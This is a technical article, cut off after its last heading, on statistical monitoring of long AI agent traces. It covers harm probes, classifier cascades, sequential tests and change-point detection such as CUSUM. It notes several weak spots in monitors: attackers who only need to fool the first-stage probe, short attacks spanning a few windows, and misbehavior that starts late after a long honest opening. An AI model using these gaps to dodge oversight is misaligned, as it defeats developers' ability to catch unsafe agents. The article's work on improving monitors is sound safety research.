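Suppose two exchanges open with the same 500 harmless tokens. One then turns into instructions for making a weapon and is labeled "harmful", while the other stays harmless. Pushing the score at every token toward the label of the whole exchange trains the probe to predict a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. A monitor shouldn't score harmless text that high, especially when a trace may contain hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens before anything goes wrong.

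In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a classifier to monitor another model's answers. At each token, the classifier predicted whether the complete answer would be harmful. During training, they gradually replaced the current score with the highest score so far. Using the highest score matches how the classifier works in use, because once it has stopped an answer, a lower score later can't undo the decision. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, since the classifier would learn from only one token at a time.

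The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses two changes to train a linear probe on exchanges with Claude. The first is to smooth the raw scores, called logits, over 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

With smoothing, one strange token has less effect, and a high score usually requires several suspicious tokens close together. The other change is to weight the penalty at each position by how harmful the probe thinks the text is there:

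L = Σ wₜ ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ).

Here y is the label of the whole exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The function σ turns a logit into a probability, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a probability that differs from the label.

Suppose a harmful exchange has 1,000 positions with a smoothed logit of −4, followed by 50 with a logit of 3. Each of the 50 gets about 1,100 times the weight of an earlier position, so the harmless opening gets only 1.8% of the total weight. The probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as safe. In a harmless exchange, the same formula gives the most weight to the highest scores, so training heavily penalizes false alarms.

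A long opening can also dilute this weighting. If the opening had a million positions at −4, it would get 95% of the weight, and training would again push the opening's score up. Its logits would have to fall to about −11 to bring its share back below 2%. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get around a model's safeguards, cutting off each exchange at 20,000 tokens. Using both changes let fewer attacks through than either alone. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks when set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Nobody has published the same comparison on million-token traces.

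When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token mean, so the probe stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The weighting still lets a few alarming words dominate. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes with such rules often flagged harmless scientific discussions because they shared terms with dangerous requests. During training, the researchers instead averaged the eight highest smoothed scores in each exchange and added a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. They exempted harmful exchanges from the penalty because real evidence can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

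When 1% of harmless exchanges triggered false alarms, their probe's recall was 35.55% higher than that of strong earlier probes. The exchanges about weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens. On more general exchanges of about 300 tokens, the gains over the *Constitutional Classifiers++* probe were small. However, requiring eight high scores doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. Neighboring 16-token windows overlap almost completely, so a single extreme token can raise 16 smoothed scores.

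### Cascades

The cost of a cascade depends on how often its small monitor, often a probe, calls in the larger model. If the small monitor costs C₁ per text, the larger one costs C₂, and a share f of texts goes on to the larger one, the average cost is

C₁ + f × C₂.

Because unsafe texts are rare, f depends almost entirely on how often the small monitor forwards safe ones. A false positive at this stage only adds computation, so the developer can set the threshold much lower than for an alarm.

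*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares three systems that judge a model's answer together with the user's input. The compute figures are relative to an older Anthropic system, whose compute is set at 100.

| System | Exchanges passed on | Relative compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language-model classifier for everything | None | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language-model classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
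| Linear probe, then a language-model classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade with two language models used about 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, although updating the larger classifier alone cut compute threefold. The cascade's small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but it ran on every exchange and so accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute, and the final system used about 40 times less than the single classifier.

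Anthropic measured the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, in a trial that did not affect users. After the probe passes an exchange to the classifier, the system decides by combining both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two made less similar mistakes than a pair of language-model classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them works. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% added compute, down from 23.7% for the original system, which also raised the share of refused queries by 0.38 percentage points.

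These rates apply to single exchanges. If errors are independent, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per step would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of 400-step runs.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade that treats a prompt as safe if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the uncertain prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in its main text and about 3% in an appendix. The lower figure fits the cost better, unless the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average. The paper doesn't report a single flag rate for the cascade.

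McKenzie and colleagues also send uncertain cases to a second model, but they define uncertain cases as those with scores closest to the median. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model checked only the 40% of texts selected this way, the model and the probe together did as well as the model alone did when it checked every text. But half the texts in their tests were high-stakes. When only one trace in 10,000 is unsafe, the median trace is almost certainly safe, and a developer would do better to send the traces with the highest scores.

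Cascades can reduce the false alarms that come from taking a maximum over many windows. Suppose a probe sends 5.5% of the windows in safe million-token traces to a larger model. With the 39-window layout, the larger model reads about two windows per trace, or roughly 107,000 tokens instead of 1.95 million. If it wrongly flags 1% of the windows it reads, about 2% of safe traces get a false alarm, compared with 32% if it read every window at the same error rate. These figures assume independent errors. The real benefit would be smaller, because the windows the probe sends are also the ones the larger model is most likely to flag.

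A cascade can miss attacks that the larger model would have caught. In the simplest design, anything the probe clears never reaches the larger model, so an attacker only has to fool the probe. Cunningham and colleagues raised this concern in their 2025 study. A cascade that started with a moving-average probe cut costs more than tenfold with little loss on fixed test prompts, but they hadn't tested it against attackers trying to fool the probe.

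For long traces, the rule that combines the probe's scores therefore limits the cascade. If the rule is a mean and an attack barely changes it, the cascade won't pass the trace to the larger model, however good that model is. A maximum or a rolling mean also shows where the score was highest, so the larger model can start reading there. If it reads only that passage, it may miss an earlier fact that explains the passage. If it reads the entire trace, it has to find the evidence in a million tokens, and in the Google DeepMind test even Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42% of the long attacks.

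## Testing for misbehavior at every step

After each new window, a monitor has to decide whether the evidence so far is strong enough to raise an alarm. Statisticians call this sequential testing. Its methods can limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole trace, however often the monitor checks.

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of safe windows and 40% of unsafe ones, and assume for now that its errors are independent. A million-token trace has 200 non-overlapping windows of 5,000 tokens each.

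### Why repeated checks break a fixed-sample test

A fixed-sample test sets the amount of data in advance. For example, the monitor could read exactly 14 windows and raise an alarm if it flagged three or more. It would raise a false alarm on about 0.25% of safe traces and miss about 4% of traces that were unsafe throughout.

But a monitor of a running agent can't wait for a fixed number of windows. Suppose it checks after every window and raises an alarm whenever fewer than 1% of safe traces of that length would have so many flags. Two flags are then enough during the first 7 windows, three during the first 22, and so on. The check at window 7 alone raises a false alarm on 0.79% of safe traces, and the check at window 22 alone does so on 0.93%. Because the two checks catch partly different traces, together they raise false alarms on 1.5%. By window 200, the monitor has raised a false alarm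 on about 4% of safe traces, four times the intended rate.

If a tester stops at the first significant result, the error rate of an ordinary significance test can reach 100% with enough data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on comparing versions of a web page, simulated this practice and found that the error rate was more than twice the intended level by 10,000 observations. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) connect the reproducibility crisis in science largely to this kind of misuse, in which researchers check their results repeatedly and decide each time whether to continue.

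### Wald's two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers used for quality control. It adds up log-likelihood ratios. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation is the logarithm of how much more probable it is if the trace is unsafe than if it is safe. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the example monitor,

flag: ln(0.4 / 0.02) = 3.00

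clean window: ln(0.6 / 0.98) = −0.49.

Let Sₜ be the sum after t windows, α the acceptable false-alarm rate per safe trace and β the acceptable miss rate per unsafe trace. After each window, the test does one of three things:

- If Sₜ ≥ ln((1 − β)/α), it raises the alarm.
- If Sₜ ≤ ln(β/(1 − α)), it declares the trace safe and stops reading.
- Otherwise, it reads the next window.

When Sₜ reaches the upper boundary, ln A, the windows so far are at least A times as probable on an unsafe trace as on a safe one. This is true of every sequence of windows that triggers an alarm, so a safe trace is at most 1/A times as likely to trigger one as an unsafe trace. The test should catch a share 1 − β of unsafe traces, so setting A = (1 − β)/α keeps the false alarm rate to about α. The same argument with safe and unsafe swapped gives the lower boundary. The actual error rates differ slightly from the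 targets because the sum usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it.

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the boundaries are 4.55 and −2.99. Two flags in the first four windows trigger an alarm. On average, the test needs about six windows for an unsafe trace and eight for a safe one, compared with 14 for the fixed-sample test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, if the observations are independent and come from one of two known distributions.

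### What a safe opening does to the sum

The test compares a trace that is safe throughout with one that is unsafe throughout. A trace that becomes unsafe late fits neither case, and its opening looks the same as a safe trace's. After seven clean windows, the sum is −3.43, so the test classifies the trace as safe and the monitor stops reading. This happens at the seventh window on 87% of safe openings. The monitor has then read 35,000 tokens and would miss anything that went wrong in the next 965,000.

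Stopping early is risky because the evidence may become clearer later. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a language model monitored another model's web-search runs and predicted which would fail. Its AUC was 0.680 halfway through a run and 0.806 at the end. These failures didn't involve misbehavior, but the result shows how much a monitor's predictions can improve in the second half of a run.

The obvious fix is to remove the lower boundary so that the monitor never stops reading. This corresponds to β = 0, so the upper boundary becomes ln(1/α) = ln 100, or 4.61. But the sum still falls while the trace is safe. On average, a safe window changes it by

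0.02 × 3.00 − 0.98 × 0.49 = −0.42,

so after 200 safe windows it is near −84. An unsafe window raises it by 0.90 on average. From −84, the sum takes about 98 unsafe windows, or 490,000 tokens, to reach ln 100. If the trace had been unsafe from the start, it would have taken about five or six windows. An attack that lasted 20 windows would leave the sum around −66, far below the boundary.

The arithmetic is right for Wald's test, which checks whether a trace is unsafe throughout, because 200 clean windows are overwhelming evidence that it isn't. But a monitor has to detect whether the trace has become unsafe at some point. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends testing deployed models for changes in behavior. CUSUM prevents clean windows from building up a negative sum by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative.

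Another way to limit the buildup is to assume that the trace can switch between states. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) does this for mathematical reasoning. Its tracker estimates whether the reasoning is in a reliable or an unreliable state, and allows for a switch before each observation. If the chance of switching to the unreliable state is 0.1% per step, the odds of being in that state before a new observation can't fall below about 1 to 1,000 (log-odds of −6.9 nats).

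The tracker's value depended on which signal it followed. On the hardest problems in one benchmark, tracking verbal signs such as self-correction gave an AUC 0.110 higher than the best standard baseline, while tracking a single numerical score gave an AUC only 0.017 higher. On competition problems from AIME 2025, both did worse than the baseline. Accumulating a signal over many steps doesn't help much if simpler summaries already capture the same information.

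### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Wald's upper boundary is one case of a more general guarantee. An e-process is a running measure of evidence, Eₜ, that starts at 1 and is never negative. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, requires the expected value of Eₜ to be at most 1 whenever someone stops, if the hypothesis under test is true, even if the decision to stop depends on the evidence so far. Here, the hypothesis is that the trace is safe.

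An e-process is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the trace is unsafe. If the trace is safe, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop betting.

The likelihood ratio behind Wald's sum is an e-process. A flag multiplies it by 20 and a clean window multiplies it by 0.612. On a safe trace, the average factor is

0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0.612 = 1,

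so the expected value stays at 1.

Ville's inequality says that if the trace is safe, the probability that Eₜ ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

1. Stop when Eₜ first reaches 1/α, or at the end of the trace if it never does.
2. By definition, the expected value of the e-process at that moment is at most 1.
3. Let p be the probability of an alarm. In that case the value is at least 1/α, and otherwise it is at least 0, so the expected value is at least p/α.
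4. Therefore p/α ≤ 1, which means p ≤ α.

The better-known Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a check at one time chosen in advance. As *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) explains, Ville's inequality extends this bound to all times at once, so the developer doesn't have to raise the threshold for extra checks. In the example, the monitor can check the ratio after every window and raise the alarm when it reaches 100, and at most 1% of safe traces will ever trigger the alarm.

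Ville's inequality gives a valid error rate for any threshold, but doesn't determine which threshold is best. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, derive the best cutoff from the base rate and the costs of the two errors. The monitor should raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches

(share of safe traces × cost of a false alarm) / (share of unsafe traces × cost of a miss).

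If one trace in 1,000 is unsafe and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is about 100.

The inequality also doesn't limit how often the monitor misses misbehavior. The sum that fell to −84 satisfies it, and so does an e-process that always equals 1 and therefore never raises an alarm.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on knowing how the monitor behaves on safe traces. Suppose it flags 10% of the windows in harmless computer security work instead of 2%. The factor then averages 2.55 per window on those traces, so the ratio is no longer an e-process. More than a quarter of such traces would eventually trigger the alarm.

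Dependence between windows can also invalidate the guarantee. When windows overlap, one odd passage can cause two flags in a row, which add 5.99 nats, enough for an alarm at the start of a trace. Song and colleagues warn that observations from successive prefixes are strongly correlated, and they call their own model misspecified for this reason.

Researchers have applied sequential tests to pure reasoning text, but to save computation rather than to catch misbehavior. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, track how often words that express uncertainty appear and stop a model that is overthinking. One of their two methods limits the probability of stopping too early on a well-posed question. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) has a similar purpose and uses e-processes because each intermediate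 step gives the rule another chance to stop wrongly.

### E-valuator

A real monitor gives graded scores, and its developer doesn't know their exact distribution or how they depend on each other. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the likelihood ratio from labeled examples, in order to detect early that an agent's run will end in a wrong answer. A second model acts as the monitor and scores each step by estimating the probability that the run will succeed.

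The method has five steps:

1. Collect finished runs with their scores and a label for whether each succeeded, and split them randomly into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a separate classifier for every step number t. It takes the first t scores and estimates gₜ, the probability of success.
3. Convert that estimate into a likelihood ratio, Mₜ = ((1 − gₜ)/gₜ) × (π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of runs that succeeded.
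4. On the second half, record the highest Mₜ that each successful run reached, and use these maximums to set a threshold.
5. On a new run, calculate Mₜ after every step and raise the alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

The second factor in step 3 removes the effect of the base rate. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives a run a 20% chance of success, then Mₜ = 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the scores so far are about six times as probable on a failing run as on a successful one.

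If Mₜ were exact, Ville's inequality would give a threshold of 1/α and step 4 would be unnecessary. Since the ratio is only an estimate, E-valuator takes the threshold from real runs. It sorts the n maximums from lowest to highest and chooses the k-th, where k is the smallest number for which

P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, at most a fraction α of future successful runs will then cause an alarm. Step 4 uses the maximum over the entire run, so the guarantee covers repeated checks and allows any dependence between steps. The guarantee would hold for any score, even a poor one, but the likelihood ratio is meant to catch more failing runs at the same false-alarm rate.

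The calibration set must also be large enough. With too few successful runs, even the highest maximum is not a safe threshold, so E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second half needs at least 299 successful runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of math problems and other questions. Two agents used tools, and the traces from a third model, Claude Sonnet 4, consisted of step-by-step reasoning. The scores were fairly uninformative, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. This table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a target false-alarm rate of 40% of successful runs:

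| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold from calibration runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Two of the methods exceeded the false-alarm limit. The variant of Ville's inequality exceeded it only slightly here, but also did so on three other datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. Of the two methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator caught far more failing runs. The comparison may somewhat overstate its advantage, since the raw score's false-alarm rate was further below the limit.

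E-valuator was also faster in most comparisons. On the MATH dataset, with a target of 30%, it flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods needed at least 6.8. Stopping suspected failures early let the system keep 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens.

These targets are much too high for a misbehavior monitor, because interrupting nearly a third of good runs would be unacceptable. The task also differed from catching misbehavior that starts late. Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step, so E-valuator was often flagging runs that had looked bad from the start. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting harmful runs as a future use.

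### Training the ratio on late onsets

A likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores doesn't have to sink during a safe opening. What matters is which unsafe traces it compares with the safe ones. Suppose traces have 400 windows, and an unsafe trace is equally likely to turn bad at any of them. The windows before the onset have the same distribution as in a safe trace, so they cancel out of the ratio. What remains is

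Mₜ = Σ wⱼ LⱼLⱼ₊₁…Lₜ (for onsets j ≤ t) + Σ wⱼ (for onsets j > t).

Here wⱼ is the probability that misbehavior starts at window j, which is 1/400, and Lⱼ is 20 for a flagged window and 0.612 for a clean one. After 200 safe windows, the second sum is 0.5, because half of all unsafe traces would not yet have misbehaved. So Mₜ is at least 0.5, while the plain likelihood ratio has fallen to around e⁻⁸⁴.

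If the trace then turns unsafe, the term for an onset at window 201 starts with a weight of 1/400 and has to grow 40,000-fold to reach 100. That growth is 10.6 nats, which takes about 12 unsafe windows instead of 98. Polson and colleagues show that a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

*E-detectors* (2022) builds change detectors from e-processes, starting a separate one at each step. It notes that the delay in detecting a change can grow with the logarithm of the onset time. That growth is small compared with plain accumulation, where every safe window adds almost half an unsafe window to the delay.

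In principle, E-valuator can learn this kind of ratio without being given the onset probabilities, because its classifiers see the entire sequence of scores, but only if the calibration traces include late onsets. If every unsafe trace in the calibration set goes wrong within the first 20 windows, the classifiers learn that a clean opening means a safe trace, and they repeat the mistake of the plain sum. This wouldn't show up in the false-alarm rate, because only safe traces determine the threshold. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of methods from several sciences, describes how, in general, ratios over whole sequences become uncontrollable or cease to exist where the data cover the possible sequences poorly.

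Even if the training data included late onsets, the method would have trouble with long traces. A classifier for step 200 can learn only from traces with at least 200 steps, and E-valuator reuses its last classifier beyond the last step number at which the training data contain both outcomes. The main experiments used logistic regression, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This sum can't represent the rule that a cluster of bad scores is alarming wherever it occurs, so catching late onsets would probably require a more flexible classifier and more data.

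### A single calibrated threshold

The evidence for sequential tests looks weaker when they are compared with a much simpler method. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, workshop paper, July 2026) presents a monitor that raises the alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The method doesn't accumulate evidence or train classifiers on the scores. It uses labeled traces only to choose the threshold, which can be done in two ways.

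The first is conformal risk control, which limits the false-alarm rate on average. With n safe calibration traces, of which k would trigger an alarm, it uses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate per safe trace. With 999 safe traces and a limit of 1%, the threshold may trigger at most nine alarms. If many developers calibrated monitors this way on separate samples, their average false-alarm rate would be at most 1%, but some of them would exceed it.

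The second way is to compute an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and use the highest threshold that keeps the bound below ε. The rate is then below ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration traces. This guarantee, which is the same kind that E-valuator gives, usually requires more data and a more cautious threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two versions of E-valuator, one using the threshold 1/α and one using a threshold from calibration runs. All four received the same scores.

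| Text monitored | What counted as unsafe | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step math solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A wrong final answer | A model trained to judge solution steps |
| Multi-turn conversations in which people attacked a chatbot | A successful attack | Llama Guard |
| Single responses from the FineHarm dataset | Harmful content | A small model fine-tuned on FineHarm |

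On the math solutions, the threshold with the confidence bound caught about as many wrong answers as E-valuator with a calibrated threshold. Conformal risk control caught more than the threshold with the confidence bound. The other version of E-valuator caught the most at strict limits, but it exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. On FineHarm, the simple thresholds caught the most, with recall close to 100%. On the attack conversations, E-valuator with a calibrated threshold did best, though no method reached 80% recall.

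The simple thresholds raised their alarms earlier on all three kinds of text. On the math solutions, their alarms came about halfway through, while E-valuator took much longer. This advantage is hard to interpret because each method's average covers only the unsafe traces it caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases near the end will look slower. Schirmer and colleagues measured the alarm's position as a share of the trace's length, which is one of several competing definitions of delay and ignores when the misbehavior began.

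The simple threshold probably did well because the scoring model in the math and conversation tests read the entire text so far at each step, so a late score could reflect everything before it. A sequential test might add more when a monitor reads each window separately, because each score then reflects only one window. If the example monitor outputs only flags, a single-score rule has to raise the alarm at the first flag, which would happen on 98% of safe traces with 200 windows. Wald's sum can require a second flag nearby before raising the alarm.

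The single threshold helps catch late onsets because earlier safe scores can't offset a bad one, so the monitor responds to a bad score at window 201 exactly as it would at window 1. But a better rule can't make up for unreliable scores. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained judge of Mistral's math solutions with the probabilities Mistral had given its own words, recall fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

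### When new traces differ from the calibration traces

Both of Schirmer and colleagues' guarantees assume that the new trace is exchangeable with the calibration traces, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them. The assumption fails if the developer updates the agent, users bring new kinds of tasks or the traces get longer.

If a monitor applies one threshold at every step, it flags a trace whenever the highest suspicion score crosses that threshold. Longer traces have more chances to cross it, so a threshold chosen on short traces causes too many false alarms on longer ones. Length can also distort a test of the monitor. In the robot experiments in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), an episode's highest score separated failures from successes almost perfectly just because they differed in length. The study therefore compared only episodes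 that had lasted equally long at each point, and developers can compare traces the same way.

The assumption allows the steps within a trace to depend on each other. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) makes this explicit by treating a complete agent run as one observation. In one experiment, a scripted agent searched for a passage, answered a question from it and checked the answer. After the researchers made the search harder, a rule calibrated only on the final answer accepted a faulty run in 12.2% of cases, above the target of 8%, while a rule calibrated on the whole run did so in 1.0%. The two rules intervened about equally often, on 59% and 58% of runs.

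Their formula for combining step scores wouldn't work on very long traces without changes, however. It is

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ),

so 400 harmless steps with a score of 0.01 each give a total of 0.98. Most of their experiments used runs with only a few stages.

If the agent or its tasks change, Opoku and Banahene can guarantee the target only up to an extra error term, which grows with the difference between old and new runs. The developer has to estimate that term. When it is large, Opoku and Banahene recommend abstaining more often or collecting new calibration runs.

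Calibration can limit the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues do this by choosing the lowest threshold that still catches enough of the unsafe calibration traces. On the math solutions, this method kept the miss rate within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. To calibrate a misbehavior monitor this way, developers would need unsafe traces that resemble future misbehavior, including in how late it starts. They can collect safe traces from ordinary use, but they have few real examples of an agent that misbehaves after hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

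## Detecting the point of change

An agent that works honestly for hours and then starts to cheat produces one kind of text before the onset and another after it. Statisticians call the task of detecting such a change quickest detection. In its standard form, the observations x₁, x₂, … follow one distribution, f₀, until an unknown onset, and a different one, f₁, from then on. A detection rule uses only the observations so far, and it should raise the alarm soon after the onset and rarely before it.

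The example monitor still flags 2% of safe windows and 40% of unsafe ones. It now reads a million-token trace in 39 overlapping windows, each 50,000 tokens wide, with a stride of 25,000. The classical results assume independent errors, so the example starts with that assumption too.

### Page's running sum

The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. It adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as Wald's test, zₜ = ln(f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)), but never lets the total fall below zero:

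S₀ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ).

The monitor raises the alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. Clean windows can cancel suspicion that has already built up, but they can't build up credit against later evidence. This table shows seven unsafe windows after a safe opening of 200 windows, for a plain sum and for CUSUM with h = 9.21:

| Window after the onset | Result | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
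| Before the onset | | −84.0 | 0 |
| 1 | Flag | −81.0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Clean | −81.5 | 2.51 |
| 3 | Flag | −78.5 | 5.50 |
| 4 | Clean | −79.0 | 5.01 |
| 5 | Clean | −79.5 | 4.52 |
| 6 | Flag | −76.5 | 7.52 |
| 7 | Flag | −73.5 | 10.51 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at the seventh window. In general, four flags within nine windows are enough, however long the safe opening was.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM on reasoning text to find where a model turns from uncertain to confident. It also gives an equivalent way to compute the sum, in which Sₜ is the largest total of any unbroken run of windows ending at t, or zero if all those totals are negative. This means CUSUM tests every possible onset at once and keeps the one that makes the trace look most suspicious. The last time the sum was at zero is an estimate of the onset, so a reviewer of a long trace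 can start reading there. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same estimate to locate where an attack string begins in a user's prompt.

### Adding up the evidence for every onset

CUSUM keeps only the strongest candidate for the onset. The Shiryaev rule instead weighs all candidates by how likely they were in advance. It assumes that each window has the same small chance p of being the onset. As Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describe it, the rule raises the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened exceeds a fixed level. If λₜ is the odds that the trace has turned unsafe, and Lₜ is the likelihood ratio of window t (20 for a flag and 0.612 for a clean window), then

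λₜ = Lₜ (λₜ₋₁ + p) / (1 − p).

The added p has the same role as CUSUM's floor, much like the chance of switching states in Song and colleagues' tracker.

A developer may not know p. Dividing the odds by p and letting p shrink toward zero gives the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which treats all onsets alike:

R₀ = 0, Rₜ = Lₜ (1 + Rₜ₋₁).

This rule uses the statistic Rₜ, which adds up the likelihood ratios from each possible onset to the present. Brodsky and Darkhovsky attribute the rule to Girshick and Rubin, and credit Moshe Pollak with proving that it is a limit of Shiryaev's rule.

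After a long clean stretch, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R settles at about 1.58. Three flags in a row then raise it to 52, 1,052 and 21,052. On the same scale, CUSUM rises to 20, 400 and 8,000, because it counts only one possible onset. With a threshold of 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts raises the alarm at the third flag, while CUSUM needs a fourth.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule also gives a simple bound on how often false alarms occur. On a safe trace, Lₜ averages 1, so R rises by one per window on average. A monitor that raises the alarm when R reaches γ therefore runs for at least γ safe windows on average before a false alarm. This mean is called the average run length. CUSUM never raises the alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts at the same threshold, so its average run length is also at least γ.

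The same argument limits the chance of a false alarm within a single trace. If the monitor stops at the alarm or after m windows, R averages at most m at that point, so the chance that R has reached γ is at most m/γ. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove the same bound for their detectors. They point out that a developer needs it because a rule can have a high average run length and still often raise a false alarm early, as long as it sometimes runs for a very long time.

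With 39 windows and γ = 10,000, the bound is 0.39%, or one false alarm in about 250 safe traces. But if one trace in 1,000 turns unsafe, p is about 1 in 39,000 per window, and at R = 10,000 there is only about a 20% chance that the trace has turned unsafe. Such an alarm may justify a closer look, but probably not stopping a day-long job.

### Lorden's bound

To study how quickly the best possible rule could react, Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged rules with a given average run length by their expected delay after the least favorable onset and history. For CUSUM, the least favorable history leaves the sum at zero just before the onset. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used a less strict criterion that averages over the histories in which no alarm has occurred yet.

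Lorden proved that when γ is large, every rule with an average run length of at least γ has a worst-case delay of at least about

ln γ / D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of an unsafe observation. Each unsafe observation therefore adds D nats of evidence on average, and raising the alarm takes roughly ln γ nats.

CUSUM reaches this bound as γ grows. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, not just in the limit. Ritov (1990) gave another proof in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure* by constructing a random way of choosing the onset for which CUSUM is the best response. Both proofs require independent observations and known distributions.

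For the example monitor,

D = 0.4 × 3.00 − 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.904 nats.

With γ = 10,000 windows, the threshold is ln 10,000 = 9.21, and the delay is 9.21/0.904, or about 10.2 windows. At a stride of 25,000 tokens, that is about 255,000 tokens. If the agent starts misbehaving in the last 250,000 tokens of a million-token trace, the run will often end before the alarm. An attack that touches only two or three windows will usually not trigger the alarm at all.

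The exact figures for this monitor differ somewhat, because its sum moves in jumps of 3.00 and overshoots the threshold. The mean delay is about 11 windows, and the average run length is around 100,000 windows, ten times the guaranteed minimum.

The delay depends much more on the quality of the window scores than on the false-alarm target. This table keeps the target and the 2% flag rate on safe windows, and changes only how often the monitor flags unsafe ones:

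| Unsafe windows flagged | D, in nats | Delay, in windows | Delay, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.084 | 109 | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 0.298 | 31 | 772,000 |
| 40% | 0.904 | 10 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 2.633 | 3.5 | 87,000 |

A monitor that flags 10% of unsafe windows would need almost three times the length of the trace to detect the change. No rule for combining its flags can avoid this, since the bound applies to every rule. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10 to the threshold, which delays detection by about 2.5 windows for the monitor that flags 40% of unsafe windows.

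Shorter windows can also reduce the delay. A trace would contain 200 separate windows of 5,000 tokens, and keeping the limit of one false alarm in about 250 traces would raise the threshold to 10.8. If the monitor were as accurate on these windows as on the longer ones, the delay would be 12 windows, or 60,000 tokens. The gain would disappear if the shorter windows made D about four times smaller, which could happen if they cut off the context that makes an action suspicious.

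### Hallucination onset, measured in tokens

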